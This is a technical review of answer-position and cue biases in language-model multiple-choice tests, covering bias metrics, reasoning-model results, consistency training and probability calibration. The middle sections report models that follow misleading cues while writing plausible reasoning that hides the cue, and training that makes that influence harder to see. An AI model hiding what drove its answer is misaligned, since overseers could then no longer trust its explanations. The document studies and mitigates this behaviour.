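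Suppose the model picks the correct option twice and two different wrong options once each. Then c = 2 and the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The sum is 1/2 × (−1/2) + 2 × 1/4 × (−1) = −0.75, and the score is 2/4 × 0.25 = 0.125. Ordinary accuracy over the four orders would be 0.5.

The next table shows the three measures for some simple kinds of behaviour. The last row averages over all 256 combinations of four random guesses.

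| Behaviour over the four orders | Accuracy | Circular | PartialCircular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option every time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct option three times | 75% | 0% | 44.6% |
| Same letter every time | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Even random guessing | 25% | 0.4% | 8.5% |

PartialCircular can therefore distinguish always guessing one letter from guessing evenly, which accuracy on a balanced key cannot do. In principle it can detect a tie-breaking effect, but the difference in score is small. The invented model from the first section, which knows 60% of the answers, would score 63.4% if it guessed evenly on the rest and 60% if it always guessed A. Counting a model's answers would tell a tester more about which letter it prefers.

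The measure can also change how two models compare. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, Google's model from late 2023, had almost the same accuracy on DivLogicEval in one run (32.2% and 32.4%). GPT-4-turbo scored higher on PartialCircular (22.1% to 18.1%) and Circular (12.3% to 8.0%), so its answers more often stayed correct when the order of the options changed. Over five runs of Gemini, the standard deviation of PartialCircular was 3.1% of its average, about as low as for accuracy, compared with 6.3% for Circular.

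#### Three demonstrations on DivLogicEval

Chung and colleagues also compared zero-shot prompts with three-shot prompts that contained one demonstration of each question type. Most models scored slightly higher or lower with the demonstrations. Only GPT-4-turbo did worse on every measure.

| GPT-4-turbo | Zero-shot | Three-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32.2% | 27.2% |
| Circular | 12.3% | 7.2% |
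| PartialCircular | 22.1% | 17.0% |

The fall in Circular means that, with demonstrations, the model lost some questions it had answered correctly in every order without them. An overriding effect would cause this. Three demonstrations can't represent four letters evenly, and if their correct letters are random, at least two will share a letter 62.5% of the time. But Chung and colleagues only compared results with and without demonstrations. They didn't vary the letters, and they suggest a different cause. In a version of the test that used logical symbols instead of sentences, three demonstrations left accuracy almost unchanged (39.1% and 38.1%) and slightly raised the other two measures. They conclude that the odd combinations of sentences confused GPT-4-turbo. Repeating the three-shot test with the demonstrations' correct options moved to other letters would show whether the letters contributed.

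### Reasoning models on shuffled LSAT questions

The most recent results come from models that are far better at logic. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 older LSAT questions twice, first with the options in their original order and then after a random shuffle. The prompts had no demonstrations, so the results bear only on option order. The table covers only the 633 logical reasoning questions, since the others test reading comprehension. Its last column shows the share of questions that a model answered correctly in one order but not in the other.

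| Model | Original | Shuffled | Right in only one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 98.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.8% | 96.5% | 3.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.9% | 92.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 54.0% | 56.9% | 28.4% |

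None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. That alone doesn't prove the scores were the same, because a significance test can miss a real difference. Ku therefore added equivalence tests, which treat two scores as equal only if the data rule out a gap of more than 2 percentage points in either direction. Over all 1,037 questions, the six larger models passed. On logical reasoning alone, GPT-5, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 passed and Kimi did not. (For QwQ-32B, Ku's summary and detailed results disagree about the separate sections.)

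For the strongest models, the small number of answers that switched between right and wrong is more informative than the equal totals. A letter preference might not change the total after a single shuffle, but if it decided many answers, many would switch as the correct option moved. GPT-5 switched on only two of the 633 logic questions. With so few undecided questions, a demonstration pattern would also have very few ties to break. Ku's experiment did not test whether demonstrations could make such a model abandon an answer it had worked out.

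The two small models, which DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, failed every equivalence test even though their totals hardly changed. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.2% on all the questions before the shuffle and 63.1% after it. The reason is the number of answers that changed. If b questions are right only in the original order and c only after the shuffle, out of n, the standard error of the difference is

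√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For this model, b = 130, c = 129 and n = 1,037, which gives a standard error of 1.55 points. The usual 90% margin is about 2.6 points either way, which is too wide to rule out a 2-point difference. GPT-5, with b = 3 and c = 2, has a margin of 0.4 points.

Small samples can be much more misleading. On the 77 questions of the April 2025 exam, the same 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.2% to 64.9% after the shuffle, an apparent gain of almost 12 points that disappeared on the larger set. Malik's few-shot trials used only 43 different questions.

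Ku concludes that the small models' answers changed at random and not because of position, since the counts b and c were nearly equal. That reasoning is weak because a model that always favoured E would also produce nearly equal counts. A random shuffle moves correct answers to E about as often as away from it.

Other results in the same paper support the conclusion better. Ku also had each model answer every question five times without changing the order. On logical reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer all five times on only 32.9% of questions. Even if only one of the five answers differed on each remaining question, two randomly chosen answers to the same question would disagree about 27% of the time, averaged over all questions. Random variation could therefore account for most or all of the changes after the shuffle.

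Ku also counted how often each model chose each letter and found no significant departure from an even spread. With 1,037 answers, a single letter chosen about 24% of the time instead of 20% would have been significant. This rules out a strong overall preference but not a weaker one among the guesses. A small model that knew half of the answers and guessed the rest could give one letter up to 28% of its guesses without the test detecting it.

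## Whether written reasoning and larger models remove the effect

Many of the largest effects of answer patterns appear in small or old models that answer immediately. Testers now often use much larger models and let them reason first, which could leave fewer questions on which the model is undecided and a pattern can affect its answer. The broadest test of this idea is Li and colleagues' study of position bias on MMLU. They compared eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4, using about 14,000 questions for each position of the correct answer.

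The table gives the placement ranges in percentage points. In the "direct" settings, the model immediately answers with a letter. In the chain-of-thought setting, the demonstrations include worked reasoning. None of the models used a built-in thinking mode here.

| Model | Direct, no demonstrations | Direct, five demonstrations | Chain of thought, no demonstrations | Chain of thought, five demonstrations |
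|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

When the models answered directly, five demonstrations raised the range in three models and lowered it in the other five. The increase was very large in Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. It must therefore have changed its choice on at least 56.9% of the questions.

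The cause of these increases is uncertain. Li and colleagues suggest that the answer letters in the demonstrations may be unevenly distributed, but in their conclusion they attribute the increases to an even distribution. They never varied the letters to test either explanation, and five demonstrations can't cover four letters evenly. They also report that models generally did best when the correct answer came first. The demonstrations may therefore have strengthened an existing preference for A, regardless of which answers they contained.

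Model size helps less than the study's summary suggests. The smallest model was by far the worst, but the others showed no clear trend with size. With direct answers and no demonstrations, DeepSeek-V4 had a larger range than Qwen3-8B, even though it has 200 times as many parameters.

Written reasoning made more difference. Without demonstrations, it lowered the range in six of the eight models, and the median fell from 8.0 to 3.4 points. With five worked examples, the median was 1.5 points. With this many questions and an accuracy of 80%, chance alone would produce a range of up to about 0.7 points, so the models with a range of 1.0 showed almost no position bias.

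GPT-5.2 is an exception, with a range of 8.1 points after five worked examples and 3.6 without any. Li and colleagues describe the bias in this setting as consistently low, which doesn't fit the 8.1-point range. The letters in the examples or their style of reasoning could be responsible, and the experiment did not separate the two.

A model can still prefer a letter even if its range is smaller. In the formula from the first section, the range is the flip rate F times the gap between the best and worst values of h(j). If reasoning halves the share of undecided questions, the range also halves, even if the model guesses as unevenly as before. The full effect of the preference could then return on a harder test.

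Li and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought test without demonstrations in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, using 1,425 questions per placement. GPT-5.2's range rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.9 in English to 29.5 in Arabic. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. The English ranges are therefore not a reliable guide to results on the Chinese version of LogiQA.

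### Are thinking models nearly immune?

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which they call thinking models, are "nearly immune" to position bias. Their multiple-choice evidence comes from two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, with thinking switched on. V3.2's accuracy varied less between positions with thinking than without. V4 had little bias left to remove, since its accuracy already varied by only 1.5 points between positions with an ordinary chain of thought. Its accuracy was slightly lower in thinking mode.

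The prompts for this comparison contained no few-shot examples, so the results support only the narrower claim that the position of the correct option has little effect on two strong models when they reason at length. Ku's LSAT results, also obtained without few-shot examples, are consistent with this.

Reasoning doesn't reduce position bias on every kind of task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) compared four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on economic choices, with and without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen3 it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. A choice that depends on a taste for risk has no correct answer, so the model may stay undecided however long it writes. Because logic questions do have correct answers, these results are a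 poor guide to strong models on logic tests. They may be a better guide to models that can't solve the question.

### Reasoning that defends a wrong answer

A model's written reasoning might show that an answer pattern influenced it. Chua and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with nine kinds of misleading cue. For most cues, they used 600 questions, a quarter from LogiQA and the rest from tests of knowledge and common sense, and they report only the combined results.

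Three of the cues use demonstrations:

- **Wrong label.** The prompt includes the test question itself as a solved example with a wrong answer, then asks it again. An instruction tells the model to ignore any incorrect labels.
- **Black square.** The square again marks the correct option in each demonstration, but the option it marks in the test question is always wrong.
- **Misleading bets.** The model judges whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the outcome. In the demonstrations, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, but in the test question the outcome goes the other way.

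In an invented example of the last cue, a player takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $10 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and wins. The bet loses $7 on average, so taking it was still a mistake. A model that has picked up the pattern will approve of the bet because it paid off.

Chua and colleagues measure the influence of a cue with the biased reasoning rate:

```
biased reasoning rate =
    share of answers that match the cued wrong option, with the cue
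  − share of answers that match the same option, without the cue
```

Subtracting how often the model makes the mistake without a cue removes the cases where it would have made that mistake anyway. GPT-3.5 chose the marked option 64.2% of the time with the black square and 12.5% of the time without a cue, which gives a rate of about 52%. The rate was 36% for the wrong label and 34% for the bets.

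These effects are too large to be explained by tie-breaking alone. Without a cue, GPT-3.5 answered 61.7% of the questions correctly. If it could solve some questions and chose evenly at random among four options on the rest, it could solve about 48.9% of the questions, since 48.9 + 51.1 / 4 = 61.7. A cue that affected only the random choices could not push accuracy below 48.9%, but accuracy fell to 35.3% with the wrong label and 28.2% with the square.

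The neutral prompt for these two cues had no demonstrations, so some of the drop may come from having demonstrations at all. That would not explain why almost two thirds of the answers went to the marked option. The comparison is cleaner for the bets because their neutral prompt also had demonstrations, and the outcome matched the quality of the bet in only half of them.

The written reasoning gave almost no sign of the bias. Chua and colleagues read 116 of GPT-3.5's biased answers to the three demonstration cues, and none mentioned the cue. They also rated the reasoning behind biased answers on MMLU. Of all the GPT-3.5 responses they reviewed, 27.2% reached the cued answer through coherent reasoning and 24.1% through reasoning with obvious logical errors. Checking for consistency would not catch the coherent ones. In one, the model argued that a falling stock of capital goods promotes growth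 because it can mean that businesses are replacing old equipment.

These results don't establish the same effect for a run of answer letters. Demonstrations whose answer was always (A) barely changed GPT-3.5's answers, so the effect seems to depend heavily on how obvious the pattern is or how directly it points to an option.

### Training a model to ignore cues

Chua and colleagues also tried to remove the influence by further training. Their method, bias-augmented consistency training, needs no correct answers:

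1. Ask the model a question without a cue, and keep its reasoning and answer, whether right or wrong.
2. Add a cue to the question that favours a randomly chosen option, such as a remark by the user that the answer is probably B. The option is sometimes the correct one, so the model can't learn to do the opposite of what the cue suggests.
3. Train the model to give its original response to the question with the cue.

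The training set contained 10,000 such pairs, half with a chain of thought and half with direct answers, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the model would still follow requests. The only cue in training was the user's suggestion, worded in many ways. A control model was trained on its own responses to questions without cues.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
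| User's suggestion (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Misleading bets | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Wrong answer placed in the model's own reply | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
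| Average without the training cue | 43% | 38% | 27% |

(For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, the figure is the share of answers that changed.)

The average over cues new to the model fell from 43% to 27%. Extra training without cues accounts for about 5 of those 16 points. Accuracy on questions without a cue fell only slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%. Training only on direct answers worked nearly as well, lowering the average to 30%. This suggests that cues influence direct answers and written reasoning in partly the same way.

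The method did not reduce bias from the order of the options, which Chua and colleagues tested by asking the model which of two replies was better and then swapping them. They suggest that the training taught the model to ignore a piece of text, and option order adds no text to ignore. A neutral prompt is also impossible for option order, because every list has an order. For demonstrations whose correct answers are all A, however, the same demonstrations with their correct options spread over different letters would make a reasonable neutral prompt.

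Training can also make a cue's influence harder to see. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied consistency training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B on LogiQA and a common-sense test, using an argument for a wrong option as the cue. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the trained models mentioned cues much less often than before in the answers that a cue had changed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the training also did not reduce the average influence of cues that were not used in training.

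The training target explains the loss. The model has to reproduce a response written without the cue, and that response naturally never mentions it. Imran and colleagues propose rewarding only the choice of answer. For each question they sample 128 answers with the cue and 128 without it, and calculate how often each set picks the cued option. Each answer to the cued prompt then receives the reward

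reward = −(p_cue − p_neutral) × (T − p_cue)

where T is 1 if the answer matches the cued option and 0 otherwise. If the model picks that option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, an answer that follows the cue receives −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer receives +0.14. The reasoning is free to mention the cue or not.

This version reduced the influence of new cues in both models, and neither became significantly less likely to mention them. The test questions were so hard that the untrained models answered only 11% to 13% correctly. The cues must mostly have determined what the models guessed, so the results provide little evidence about whether the training protects answers the model can work out.

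In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four such methods on two small models that answered directly with a letter, using questions from LogiQA and three other tests. All four methods reduced the influence of the cue used in training. But cues that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as cues that named a wrong one, so the models had learned to ignore the cue without learning to judge it. Ignoring the cue would still be the right response to a run of letters in the demonstrations, because such a run is no evidence about the answer on a balanced test.

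The training usually had a strong effect when the cue came before the answer options, as it did in the training data, and a much weaker effect when the cue came after them. Few-shot demonstrations also come before the options, but the training did not include few-shot cues, and the models improved less on types of cue they had not been trained on.

The training seems to leave the underlying mechanism in place. Gupta and colleagues located a small group of attention heads that carry a cue to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values from a prompt without a cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

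The reward method's apparent success in the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, was partly due to a preference for the letter D. After training with this method, the model answered D on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that answers D regardless of the question will appear to resist every cue that names another letter. When Gupta and colleagues accounted for this preference, the method's advantage over the original consistency training on new cues nearly disappeared in Gemma-2-2B but remained in the larger model.

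### How often reasoning models mention the cue

Reasoning models explain what changed their answers more fully than ordinary models do, but their explanations are still far from complete. Chua and Evans tested three reasoning models and seven ordinary models, all writing a chain of thought, on MMLU with the black square and the wrong label. Another model judged whether each model acknowledged in its reasoning that the cue had affected its choice. Repeating the cue's text did not count.

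| Model | Switched to the square | Acknowledged it | Switched to the wrong label | Acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 12.9% | 25.2% | 9.5% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 21.6% | 35.0% | 21.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1% | 0.6% | 20.2% | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 15.8% | 17.1% | 15.4% | 13.6% |
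| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.9% | 0.6% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 3.1% | 14.3% | 0.0% |

The acknowledgement figures are percentages of switched answers. Chua and Evans say Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best ordinary model on the square, although their detailed results list 3.9% for Grok-2.

Of the three reasoning models, only DeepSeek-R1 switched less often than its ordinary counterpart. Gemini's reasoning version and QwQ switched slightly more often than theirs. Combining the two columns gives the share of questions on which a model followed the square without saying so. This share was about 14% for Gemini's reasoning version and 15% for the ordinary one, and 13% for QwQ compared with 14% for Qwen2.5. Only DeepSeek clearly improved, from 20% to 10%. Someone who reads the reasoning to find affected answers would therefore miss almost as many with Gemini's reasoning version and QwQ as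 with their ordinary counterparts.

Some of the acknowledgements show the model overriding its own reasoning. In one example, Gemini chose the marked option "even though my calculation shows (A) is correct", because it had inferred that the user wanted it to follow the format of the examples. In such a case the model has treated the pattern as an instruction rather than copied a mark by accident, and a prompt that explains what the examples are for might prevent that.

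Chua and Evans suspect that training explains why ordinary models so rarely acknowledge the cues that influence them. Developers often train these models with a grader that scores the whole response, and it may mark down an explanation that cites an odd cue. Chua and Evans had no access to the real graders, but when they asked GPT-4o to act as one, it usually preferred the response that left the cue out. Developers reward reasoning models mainly for correct final answers, which puts less pressure on the explanation.

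A tester who reads only the final response may also miss the bias. Young gave twelve open reasoning models hints within the question, such as a professor's opinion or a supposed answer key. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. GPT-OSS-120B referred to hints in 93% of its traces and in none of its final responses. These rates may not apply to letter patterns, because every hint in the comparison was an explicit statement.

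### A run of Bs in recent large models

Most recent experiments put the cue in the question, but Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, put a letter pattern in the demonstrations. They gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 five-option questions from MedQA, a medical test, and asked for one to three sentences of reasoning before the answer. Each prompt had three demonstrations, and the experiment included both a matched and a mismatched condition:

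| Model | Demonstration answers A, D, E | Answers B, B, B, correct answer at B | Answers B, B, B, correct answer elsewhere | Wrongly chose B in the last condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 86% | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 92% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 80% | 97% | 1% |

The models showed no sign of following the pattern. Accuracy did not rise when the correct answer was at B or fall when the correct answer was elsewhere. In the mismatched condition, the three models chose B in 5 of their 19 errors (26%), close to the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options. None of the explanations mentioned position.

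Gemini's results even go against the pattern. It scored 17 points lower when the correct answer was at B than when it was elsewhere. That difference is too large to be chance on the same 100 questions. The model may have avoided a fourth B in a row, or one of the runs may have been faulty. Afolabi and colleagues offer no explanation.

When Afolabi and colleagues removed the demonstrations and added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the same models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Their accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of its explanations, while GPT-5 and Gemini never did. Large models can therefore still switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the prompt names the wrong one as correct, but three identical answer letters in the demonstrations did not have that effect.

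Young's study includes a similar contrast. Besides testing written hints, Young moved a wrong option to A without adding any text or demonstrations. The twelve models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 trials (3%), which is within the range Chua and Evans found for random variation. The most effective written hint, a claim to have seen the answer key without permission, changed 54% of the answers.

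Afolabi and colleagues' result is the most relevant to current few-shot tests, but it comes from medical questions that were fairly easy for these models. With only 19 errors, the true share of errors at B could be from about 9% to 51%, so the study could have missed a moderate bias on questions where the models were undecided. A harder logic test would contain many more such questions.

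## Correcting the answer probabilities

When a model answers directly with a letter, a tester can correct the probabilities afterwards without changing the prompt. The tester estimates how strongly the prompt favours each letter regardless of the question, then divides each letter's probability by the estimate for that letter. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain these estimates.

### Contextual calibration

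Zhao and colleagues proposed the simplest version, contextual calibration, alongside their measurements of majority label bias and recency bias. The tester keeps the demonstrations, replaces the test question with a "content-free" text such as "N/A", and reads the probability of each letter. These probabilities are p_cf. An example with invented numbers:

```
                         A      B      C      D
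p_cf ("N/A")           0.40   0.20   0.20   0.20
p (the real question)  0.38   0.34   0.16   0.12
p / p_cf               0.95   1.70   0.80   0.60
```

Without the correction, the model's answer is A. But A is slightly less probable with the real question than with no question at all, while B has risen from 0.20 to 0.34. The corrected answer is therefore B. A can still win, as long as the model gives it more than twice the probability of any other letter. In general,

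corrected answer = the letter y with the highest p(y | demonstrations, question) / p_cf(y)

With only two possible answers, dividing by p_cf amounts to moving the threshold between them. For one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, so dividing by p_cf has the same effect as labelling a review positive only when GPT-3 gives that label a probability above 61.8%.

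The estimate covers everything in the prompt that favours a letter, as well as any letter prior the model has without the demonstrations. To measure the demonstrations' contribution, a tester can run "N/A" with and without them and compare the two sets of probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3 with up to eight demonstrations. The table gives accuracy before and after the correction. CB and RTE, the two inference tasks, are the most similar to logic tests.

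| Task | 2.7B, one-shot | 2.7B, four-shot | 175B, one-shot | 175B, four-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 33.0 → 59.6% | 43.3 → 71.1% | 62.1 → 77.1% | 61.0 → 85.9% |
| TREC | 24.3 → 36.8% | 25.8 → 38.6% | 57.7 → 75.7% | 60.2 → 69.7% |
| DBPedia | 25.9 → 61.6% | 61.0 → 66.0% | 79.3 → 85.3% | 84.6 → 86.9% |
| CB | 33.8 → 33.0% | 43.5 → 54.2% | 50.9 → 51.8% | 45.2 → 60.7% |
| RTE | 49.6 → 50.4% | 44.0 → 54.5% | 62.9 → 62.8% | 58.7 → 60.4% |

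The gains are very large for topic labels but much less consistent on CB and RTE. Calibration also removed most of the loss from adding a single demonstration. When both the zero-shot and one-shot predictions were calibrated, the small model's loss shrank from 11.7 to 3.6 points on AG News and from 6.7 to 2.0 on TREC, and on DBPedia it became a gain.

Zhao and colleagues also searched for the best set of divisors on AG News, using questions with known answers. Contextual calibration came close to that optimum without using any answers.

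### How "content-free" inputs go wrong

The method assumes that "N/A" favours no answer by itself, and the choice of text affects accuracy. In one-shot classification of film reviews, Zhao and colleagues measured 66.5% accuracy without calibration, 74.2% with "N/A", 69.1% with "the" and 79.4% with "the man." Averaging the probabilities from "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string gave 79.0%, and they used this average in their main experiments.

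Averaging doesn't help when the task's format gives an empty input a meaning. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examines QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In the content-free prompt, the question and the sentence both read "N/A". Because the two texts match, the model leans towards saying that one entails the other, and the correction then pushes real predictions the wrong way. In the small version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, accuracy on QNLI fell from 81.2% to 56.9%.

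Logic questions have a similar structure, with premises, a question and several options that depend on each other. A tester has to decide whether to replace the options too. Replacing every option with "N/A" makes them all equally good, but the model may treat four identical options differently from four real ones.

Very small values of p_cf cause a separate problem. Suppose the model gives D a probability of 0.1% on "N/A" and 1% on a real question. The ratio for D is 10, so D beats any letter with a p_cf of 10% or more, however high that letter's probability is on the real question. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) sets a minimum of 10⁻¹⁰ for the divisor, which prevents division by zero but would not change the result in this example.

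Guo and Yuan suggest predicting when the correction will fail by comparing a model's bias toward a label on content-free prompts with its bias on real inputs. They applied the correction to models that almost always gave the same label, regardless of the film review or safety question. In the most severe cases, it never worked when the content-free prompts reproduced less than 55% of the bias on real inputs (0 of 18), but it worked in four of five cases when they reproduced at least 80%.

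### Random words from the task

In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that a task's vocabulary can bias a model toward one label even when the words are in random order, a bias that testing with "N/A" cannot reveal. They had GPT-J classify tweets as hateful or neutral. When they replaced the tweet with random English words, the model favoured neither label. When they drew the random words from the task's tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%.

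They measure this domain-label bias as half the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

bias = ½ Σ | P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the task) |

If random English words give an even 50%, the tweets have a bias of ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45.

Their correction, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with such random texts. The tester collects the words of all the unlabelled questions, draws as many as an average question contains, and records the label probabilities. Fei and colleagues repeat this 20 times and divide by the average:

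corrected answer = the label y with the highest p(y | question) / [ (1/20) Σ p(y | random text) ]

They tested domain-context calibration on 24 classification datasets with eight demonstrations, and measured macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and then averages over the labels. The method raised macro-F1 by an average of 20% in GPT-J and 18% in GPT-3. The gains were largest where domain-label bias was strong. On three tweet tasks with strong bias, GPT-J scored 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with domain-context calibration. Doubling the number of demonstrations to 16 made little difference to any of these scores.

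Part of the improvement came from dropping "N/A", which had pushed GPT-J's corrected predictions on sentiment tasks towards "positive". A single random English word worked better on average. More words helped further, and words from the task helped most.

This last advantage probably matters less for lettered options, because the words in a seating puzzle have no obvious connection with the letter B, whereas the words in hostile tweets are naturally associated with "hate". Random words also have the same problem as "N/A" when a question has several related parts. On QNLI, domain-context calibration lowered the small PaLM 2's accuracy to 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds accidental relations between the scrambled texts and the demonstrations.

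### Clusters of probabilities

Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, avoid artificial inputs altogether. They noticed that the best threshold between two labels changes with the model and the prompt, and that questions with the same correct answer tend to receive similar probabilities. The method looks for these groups:

1. Run the prompt on a set of unlabelled questions and record the log-probability of every label for each.
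2. Fit one bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster per label to these points. The fit depends on its starting values, so Han and colleagues repeat it 100 times.
3. Match each cluster to a label so that the clusters' average log-probabilities for their own labels add up to the highest total, and keep the fit with the best total.
4. Give each test question the label of the cluster that makes its probabilities most likely.

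For example, suppose a biased model produces two clusters of film reviews. In the first, the average log-probabilities are −0.2 for positive and −1.7 for negative (82% and 18%). In the second, they are −0.6 and −0.8 (55% and 45%). Choosing the more probable label would make a typical review in either cluster positive. Matching the first cluster to positive and the second to negative gives a total of −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0, while the reverse gives −1.7 − 0.6 = −2.3. The first total is higher, so the method labels the reviews in the second cluster negative.

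Prototypical calibration averaged 13 points higher accuracy than uncorrected predictions and 6 points higher than contextual calibration across nine classification tasks and five models with 0.8 to 176 billion parameters.

However, the clusters can be unstable. On QNLI, the small PaLM 2's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 17.7 points across five sets of demonstrations. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the large PaLM 2's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.4%. Zhou and colleagues also found that the method needed more than 500 unlabelled questions to become stable, about a quarter of the questions in AR-LSAT. The model must also be able to do the task to some extent. If it is close to guessing on a logic test, questions with the answer A will look much like questions with the answer B, and there will be no meaningful clusters.

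### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues return to a single shift per answer, but estimate it from the real test questions. For each letter, batch calibration averages the log-probability over a batch of M unlabelled questions and subtracts this average from the letter's log-probability on each question:

score(y) = log p(y | question) − (1/M) Σ log p(y | question i)

If the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters and the questions are otherwise similar, the content of the questions should favour each letter about equally over the batch. A higher average probability for one letter then comes from the prompt or from the model's own bias towards that letter. The method needs no extra runs of the model, and about ten questions were enough for a good estimate in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

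The four methods were compared on 13 tasks, most of which involve judging how two texts are related. Each prompt contained one demonstration per label. The task in ANLI, shown in the last column, is to judge whether a statement follows from a passage.

| Correction | Small PaLM 2, average | Large PaLM 2, average | Small PaLM 2, QNLI | Small PaLM 2, RTE | Small PaLM 2, ANLI (round 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
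| None | 66.2% | 75.2% | 81.2% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Contextual | 62.4% | 77.8% | 56.9% | 79.8% | 42.5% |
| Domain-context | 65.0% | 76.9% | 65.6% | 76.8% | 40.3% |
| Prototypical | 67.7% | 76.1% | 69.8% | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Batch | 74.4% | 81.1% | 82.5% | 83.5% | 59.8% |

Batch calibration had the highest average accuracy for both models and was the only method that improved the small model on all three inference tasks shown. But it lowered accuracy in some cases. For example, the large model lost about 3 points on two tasks that ask whether sentences mean the same thing.

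Guo and Yuan found an even wider gap between the methods. In 45 of 86 conditions with eight demonstrations, the model's label probabilities favoured the same word almost regardless of the question. Contextual calibration fixed 16 of these. Batch calibration restored balanced predictions in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the probabilities no longer held any usable information about the question after the shift.

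In the 36 repaired cases, the bias had overridden the right answer rather than broken a tie. The model could still tell the answers apart, and a constant shift was enough to recover the right one. So a model that outputs the wrong letter may still be able to distinguish the right answer from the others.

### When the answer key is uneven

A batch average can't separate unwanted bias toward a letter from a real imbalance in the answer key. Suppose a test designer has moved every correct answer to A, as in the experiments that measure placement range, and an unbiased model takes the test. On the easier half of the questions, it gives the correct letter 70% and each other letter 10%. On the harder half, it gives the correct letter 40% and each other letter 20%, so it still answers every question correctly.

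| | A | B, C or D (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the test | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Easier question, probability / average | 0.70 / 0.55 = 1.27 | 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67 |
| Harder question, probability / average | 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73 | 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33 |

With batch calibration, the model gets every harder question wrong, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The probabilities in the table are divided by plain averages, but averaging the log-probabilities gives the same choices. A tester correcting such runs should therefore take the average from a version of the test with a balanced key.

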